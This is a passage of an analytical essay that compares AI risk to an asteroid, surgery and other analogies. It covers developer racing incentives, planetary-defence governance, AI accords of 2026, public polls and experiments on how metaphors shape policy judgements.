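| This developer races | 108 | 93.5 |

Each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does. Yet when both race, each gets 93.5 instead of the 100 each would get if both stopped. Everyone else gets 85, because they share the danger and have no chance of the prize.

To a single developer in this position, AI looks like an asteroid because it will arrive whatever that developer does. Unlike an asteroid, though, the rival can agree to stop. If both developers knew that inspectors would catch anyone who raced and impose a penalty of 10, racing alone would be worth 98 and racing against a rival would be worth 83.5. Stopping would then be the better choice whether or not the rival raced.

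Such an agreement is harder to reach if one side does not believe in the danger. A rival who thinks the risk is zero values racing alone at 120, so the penalty would have to exceed 20. Häggström answers the "but China" objection by saying that Chinese leaders are probably no more eager than American ones to destroy the world. That is a good reason to negotiate with them, but they may still disagree about whether superintelligence would destroy the world. Either side might also cheat in secret, which Bostrom lists among the ways a pause could fail.

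Tegmark cites human cloning as proof that people can give up a profitable technology. Scientists and the public found it repellent, governments eventually banned it, and it never became common. This refutes the idea that people always build whatever makes money. It is weaker evidence that they could stop a race for superintelligence, because cloning people would give a country no quick military advantage over its rivals.

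Competition could still justify a careful developer staying in the race if that developer's presence made catastrophe less likely. The developer would have to show this, since in the example a second developer raises the risk from 10% to 15%. Häggström adds that explaining why companies race does not excuse them. A developer does not gain people's permission to risk their lives just because a rival is willing to do so.

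### Who would decide on an asteroid

Governments have made more formal preparations for an asteroid. In 2013, the year an asteroid exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than 1,000 people, the United Nations endorsed two bodies. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) connects observatories and astronomers, who must share what they find. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings together space agencies to plan a response. The group had 20 members by October 2025, according to SMPAG's *Summary of the 25th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025).

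The network notifies the UN when the probability of an impact passes 1%, and again if it passes 10% (IAWN, 2025). The planning group becomes active if the probability is above 1% and the object is more than 50 metres wide. Asteroid 2024 YR4 was the first real test of these thresholds. SMPAG's *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025) reports that three computing centres agreed in January 2025 that the risk had passed 1%, and the UN then alerted all its member states for the first time. The planning group met two days later and again the following week, and both times decided it was too early to act.

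Neither body can order a deflection. The planning group would send its proposals to the UN General Assembly, and nations would then decide what to do, according to IFLScience's *An inside look at how humanity is dealing with the threat*. Nations have not agreed how they would make that decision. Byers, Boley and Hook (2023) argue in *Planetary Defence Decision Tree* that who decides could affect the outcome more than which mission is chosen.

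*Planetary Defence* (Byers and Boley, 2023) explains the gaps in the law on deflecting asteroids. The UN Security Council could authorise a mission, but only with nine of its 15 votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. A veto could block a needed mission or a reckless one. If the Council failed to agree, a country might act alone. No rule directly forbids a country from deflecting an asteroid, but a 1963 treaty bars the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom and India from setting off nuclear explosions in space. China and France never joined it.

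A government that broke the ban could plead necessity, but it would have to prove that it had no other way to avert a grave and imminent danger and that it had not seriously harmed other countries' essential interests. It would also owe compensation for any damage its spacecraft caused on Earth, even if it was not at fault, although the damage from a failed deflection could cost more than any country could pay.

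In a 2019 exercise, experts imagined an asteroid 140 to 220 metres wide on course for the Denver area. In the scenario, space agencies launched six spacecraft to ram it, and three reached it. They pushed the main body off course but broke off a piece 60 metres wide, which headed for New York. Officials had argued for too long about sending a nuclear device as a backup, so they could not save the city. Deflecting an asteroid can therefore also endanger people who were safe before and did not choose the risk.

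Legal experts advising the planning group have suggested that the General Assembly could pass a resolution expressing broad consent to a mission. Such a resolution may be the closest existing model for the worldwide consent that Häggström wants for superintelligence. But only governments would vote, and each of the 193 member states has one vote whatever its population.

### What governments and companies have agreed about AI

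The main arrangements for AI in late 2026 are voluntary. On 29 September, leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An auditor may discover that a company is ignoring its own safety rules, but the public would still not know whether the company should be building superintelligence at all.

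Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web noted in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so a developer can still argue that rivals will carry on.

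The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September, would be binding, but it has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objected in November that it would criminalise AI that people already use. Because elected representatives would decide, the bill comes closer to democratic consent than the voluntary promises do. But it would bind only developers subject to American law, and people in the rest of the world would have no vote on it.

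| | Large asteroid | Powerful AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the warning | A UN-endorsed network that shares its data | Companies, testers and researchers, with no worldwide duty to report |
| What triggers a warning | A 1% chance of impact | No agreed level of risk |
| Who plans the response | A group of 20 space agencies | Companies and governments, mostly separately |
| Who decides | Governments, by no agreed procedure | Mostly the developers, within national law |
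| Who answers for private companies | Their governments, under the Outer Space Treaty | It depends on national law |

The last row may matter most. Byers and Boley point out that if Elon Musk's company SpaceX tried to deflect an asteroid by itself and caused damage abroad, the US government would be responsible under international law. That gives the government a strong reason to supervise the company. No comparable treaty holds governments responsible for damage their AI companies cause in other countries.

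### What the public has been willing to accept

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on building superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, as well as "strong public buy-in". Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists signatories as different as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Under these two conditions, neither scientists nor the public could approve the project alone. The statement does not specify how much agreement is enough or which countries' citizens count.

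The institute also surveyed 2,000 American adults. *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% opposed developing superhuman AI until it is proven safe, while 5% supported fast, unregulated development. Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. That goes beyond the result, because the 95% includes people who would allow development under regulation and anyone who had no opinion. The Future of Life Institute's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) reports that most respondents expected someone to build superhuman AI anyway, but this does not mean they agreed to it.

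The institute campaigns for a ban, so other pollsters' results are a useful check. Gallup found that 80% of American adults would keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% would put speed first. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents agreed. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), based on a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that most preferred measures for safe deployment to either an outright ban or no regulation. This is compatible with the 64%, because people who want proof of safety first may not want a permanent ban.

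Americans therefore seem to want AI developers to be more cautious, but these results do not show how much risk they would accept for a large benefit. Häggström suspects that if ordinary people were asked to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years, most would think the question mad. He may be right, but he is guessing. A useful survey would state both sides of the gamble, such as a 5% chance that everyone dies and a good chance of another century of healthy life. It would also include people in places like Lagos and Shanghai, who would face the same danger as Americans.

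## Checking whether the comparison has steered the judgement

People's answers to such a survey might depend on whether they had just heard about an asteroid or an operation. A comparison can draw their attention to a danger they had ignored, which is useful if the danger is real. It can also change how probable they think the danger is, which is a mistake if the comparison is the only cause, because an asteroid's path is no evidence about AI. Finally, it can change which remedy they prefer, which is reasonable if it reminds them of something relevant, but not if it makes them forget an option.

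### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiments on metaphor and policy are about crime, and they test only the choice of remedy. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 American students a paragraph about rising crime in an invented city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting it. Both groups saw the same crime figures and then wrote down what the city should do. Among those who read about a beast, 74% favoured enforcement, such as more police and prisons, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. The rest favoured reforms such as better schools. Only 3% said the metaphor had influenced them, while most pointed to the crime figures.

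In later experiments, changing the single word "beast" to "virus" had almost as large an effect. The change had no effect when the metaphor came in the last sentence instead of the first, or when people only gave a synonym for the word before reading a paragraph without the metaphor. Thibodeau and Boroditsky infer that an early metaphor shapes how people understand the facts that follow. If they are right, it matters that Tegmark's essay begins with the asteroid. But the evidence that a late metaphor has no effect comes from one experiment with fewer than 200 people.

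Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, found that the effect persisted when people chose from a list of policies. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, could not reproduce it in four experiments, one in the Netherlands (253 people) and three in the United States (259, 252 and 1,026 people). They added a version that called crime simply a "problem", and another that removed phrases that might reinforce the metaphor, such as "defense systems have weakened". None of these changes made a significant difference to the policies people chose.

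In two of their experiments, people also gave their preferences before reading the text. Afterwards, all groups had moved towards enforcement, whichever word they had read. The information about crime apparently affected them more than the metaphor did.

In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied that people had rated one of the policies, neighbourhood watch programmes, as closer to enforcement in 2011 but closer to reform by 2014. They combined data from Steen and colleagues' largest experiment with data from a new one of their own, 876 people in all. If neighbourhood watch counts as enforcement, 54% of the "beast" readers and 61% of the "virus" readers chose enforcement, the reverse of the original result. If it counts as reform, the figures are 34% and 30%, which is the same direction as the original result but a much smaller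 effect.

A result is weak evidence if it reverses when one answer is classified differently. Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore ran another experiment in which people chose only between police patrols and education. This time 61% of the "beast" readers and 53% of the "virus" readers chose patrols.

The table compares the main results. Its last column gives Cohen's *w*, a standard measure of how much two groups' answers differ. A value of 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium.

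| Experiment | People | Enforcement after "beast" | Enforcement after "virus" | Effect size (*w*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011: several vivid phrases | 455 | 74% | 56% | 0.18 |
| The same, 2011: one word | 246 | 71% | 54% | 0.16 |
| The same, 2011: choosing what to investigate | 178 | 40% | 22% | 0.18 |
| The same, 2011: metaphor in the last sentence | 172 | 31% | 36% | 0.04, reversed |
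| Steen and colleagues, 2014: largest experiment, first choice of policy | 697 | 53% | 55% | 0.02, reversed |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015: two policies | 521 | 61% | 53% | 0.09 |

(The table leaves out answers that fitted neither category, and the 329 people in Steen and colleagues' experiment who read that crime was a "problem".)

A smaller German study found an effect in the same direction as the original, but its results are inconclusive. *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (Christmann and Göhring, 2016) tested 115 students and graduates. Those who read about a beast suggested enforcement more often, with an effect size of about 0.2, but this result excludes the quarter of participants who gave equal weight to both kinds of measure. When Christmann and Göhring included them, as the original study had, the difference was no longer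 statistically significant.

A metaphor can probably change which remedy people choose, but often by only a few percentage points. In 2011, Thibodeau and Boroditsky stressed that the metaphor made more difference than being a Republican or a Democrat. But in their 2015 experiment with two policies, choices differed by 22 points between the parties and only 8 between the metaphors. Experiments on other political subjects also tend to find small effects, though somewhat larger ones when a metaphor organises the whole account of an issue. Tegmark's essay uses the asteroid this way, so the effect of changing one word may understate its influence.

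### Do warnings of extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics of the warnings about AI often say that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as spreading misinformation or discriminating against job applicants. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Everyone then rated what AI might do.

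The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, that concern rose slightly. In the second, people rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a drop just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The drop did not appear in the third and largest experiment, where people in all groups thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

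These results suggest that individuals can worry about more than one kind of harm. But a government department with a fixed budget can spend more on one problem only by spending less on others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoes and Gilardi's experiments leave open how extinction warnings affect funding and regulation. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

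Swoboda and colleagues doubt that such a shift has happened. They point out that in 2024 California's governor signed several bills against deepfakes and other current problems, but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. This is a good counterexample to the claim that warnings of extinction always win politicians' attention, but it does not show how much attention current harms would have received without those warnings.

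Warnings of extinction may be a poor way to get attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that such warnings have not produced lasting public action because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot connect the danger with their own lives. They conclude, partly from a test of messages with 1,063 people, that concern rises when the subject is more personal, such as jobs, relationships or mental health. The asteroid comparison is easy to picture, but it also brings mass death to mind and has little to do with most people's daily lives.

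None of these experiments tested the asteroid comparison, and there seems to be no published test of it against surgery, Russian roulette or nuclear weapons. Hoes and Gilardi used headlines about AI itself, so the effect may have come from the reported danger rather than any imagery. A direct test could borrow the design of *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), which asks people for their views before and after they read differently worded articles about AI. Every reader would get the same facts and the same 10% risk, but some articles would compare AI to an asteroid, some to an operation, and some to nothing. Separate questions about concern, probability and policy would show which of the three had changed.

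### Comparisons in policy and debate

The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas's review of the literature on AI metaphors, describes five stages at which metaphors can influence a technology, from its invention and academic study onwards. According to Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies an overview* (2025), Maas sorted 55 analogies into five groups by the aspect of AI they emphasise. The analogy a lawyer or official chooses matters because each aspect suggests different questions. For example, calling AI a tool invites questions about its user, while calling it an asteroid invites questions about how to stop it. A review of this kind can identify ways in which a metaphor might affect policy, but it does not measure how often one has changed a law.

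A comparison can do most harm when it supplies the premise that people dispute. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for disputed premises in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which features long interviews with many scientists and technology leaders. They used two language models to break the guests' arguments into premises independently, and a third to combine the results. Each premise was labelled as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgement. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the arguments and had no reservations about 196.

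Koçak and colleagues paired optimistic with pessimistic arguments about existential risk and looked for the disagreements that led to the others. About 40% of these concerned causes, 26% forecasts, 19% current facts and only 11% values. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

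Both men used comparisons to defend their positions. LeCun said that a personal AI assistant would block manipulative messages from other AI systems as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Spam filters let some messages through, but this is tolerable only because a single one rarely does much damage. The comparison therefore holds only if the assistant's failures are also minor, which Yampolskiy denies. Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. The laws of physics rule out perpetual motion, but no known law rules out such control, so anyone who accepts his comparison has already accepted most of his conclusion.

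Listeners can easily miss such assumptions because speakers often leave them unstated. The models classified about a third of causal claims and more than 40% of value judgements as implicit. Those classifications are interpretations, and the guests on one podcast do not represent everyone who argues about AI. The finding that few disagreements were about values also concerns whether AI is an existential threat, not when people should build it. Disputes about timing depend heavily on values, as Bostrom's calculations show when they count only people now alive.

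### What each comparison leaves out

Critics say the asteroid comparison leaves out AI's benefits, the possibility of gradual change and the responsibility of the people who build it. Leaving out the benefits favours a permanent ban, leaving out gradual change favours a single early decision, and leaving out the builders' responsibility favours a technical rescue over a law or an agreement. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* similarly argues that describing AI as if it were a person can obscure the human decisions behind it.

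The surgery comparison biases judgement the other way. It leaves out the need for other people's consent and the loss of future generations, so the gamble looks like a private medical decision.

Every comparison leaves something out, so an omission alone doesn't prove distortion. Tegmark discusses AI's benefits in the same essay as the asteroid, and Bostrom says that his calculations leave out future generations. The charge of distortion is fair when including the missing fact would change the conclusion. AI's possible benefits hardly affect the case for studying how AI systems fail, since those benefits also depend on avoiding catastrophe, but they could overturn the case for a permanent ban. A speaker who uses the asteroid to defend such a ban should therefore tell listeners what they would lose.

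### The charge that talk of doom serves the companies

Some critics think warnings of extinction help AI companies, because a product that might end the world sounds extremely powerful, which could attract investors. Swoboda and colleagues trace several versions of this charge. A 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* argued that the doomsday story encourages nations to race and lets a small group of executives dominate discussions of regulation. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru called it a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI.

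Swoboda and colleagues answer that the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise in investment. They add that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products, and that frightening the public is a risky way to avoid regulation. Many academics and campaigners with no stake in AI companies have also signed warnings. These replies weaken the claim that the companies invented the danger, but some executives may still exploit a fear they sincerely share, for instance by asking for rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

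A speaker's interest in a claim does not make it false. If a company that sells deflection systems announces an approaching asteroid, astronomers can check the orbit, and the company's motives then no longer matter. Motives matter more when listeners have to rely on the speaker's word. Nobody can check the probability of an AI catastrophe the way astronomers can check an orbit, so it is reasonable to give less weight to an estimate from someone who profits from it. Listeners don't need to discount that person's arguments, because they can examine the premises themselves.

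The same standard applies to every side. Executives who dismiss the danger may profit from continued growth, and organisations that campaign against superintelligence depend on donors who fear it. One of Swoboda's co-authors works at such an organisation, the Future of Life Institute. That is a reason to read their defence of the warnings carefully, but it does not refute their point about ChatGPT.

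### A substitution test

A listener can check what a comparison contributes by removing it and then trying another:

1. Restate the argument without the comparison, writing down every premise the conclusion needs, including what will happen if nobody builds the technology.
2. Put a rival comparison in its place, with the same probability of catastrophe.
3. Find the premise that changed, and look for evidence about it that concerns AI itself.

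Suppose someone says, "We would deflect an asteroid that had a 10% chance of killing everyone, so we should never build superintelligence." Without the asteroid, the argument needs at least three premises: that superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone, that people can prevent it from being built, and that they would lose little by never having it. The speaker did not state the last premise. It came from the comparison, because people lose nothing of value when an asteroid misses Earth.

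A listener can test the comparison by replacing the asteroid with an operation that has a 10% chance of killing the patient. The risk is the same and the patient can still refuse, but refusing means dying of the disease. Only the premise about what people lose by refusing has changed, and the conclusion may change with it. The listener should therefore ask how much superintelligence could add to what ordinary medical research will achieve, which can't be learned from either comparison.

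The test works in the other direction too. Someone might say, "A dying man would accept an operation with a 10% risk, so we should build superintelligence now." Stated plainly, the argument depends on four assumptions: people will die without superintelligence, waiting would not make it much safer, those at risk have agreed, and no one else would be lost if it failed. If we replace the operation with an asteroid that carries a cure and has a 10% chance of killing everyone, the cure is still valuable, but the danger extends to people who never agreed to it and to all later generations. Evidence can show whether people consent, but whether future generations count is a moral question that the listener has to answer directly.

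A listener should write the answers down, because people are poor judges of what has influenced them. In their 2015 study, Thibodeau and Boroditsky found that people who had forgotten whether crime was described as a beast or a virus were as affected by the word as those who remembered it. The listener should also write down an estimate of the risk before changing the comparison. If the estimate drops from 10% to 5% when an operation replaces the asteroid, the comparison caused the change, since the evidence about AI is the same.

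The case for finding out how AI systems fail before building more powerful ones does not depend on which comparison a speaker prefers. People would want to track an asteroid before deciding whether to deflect it, a patient would want the surgeon to examine him before operating, and even someone forced to play Russian roulette would want to know how many rounds were in the gun.
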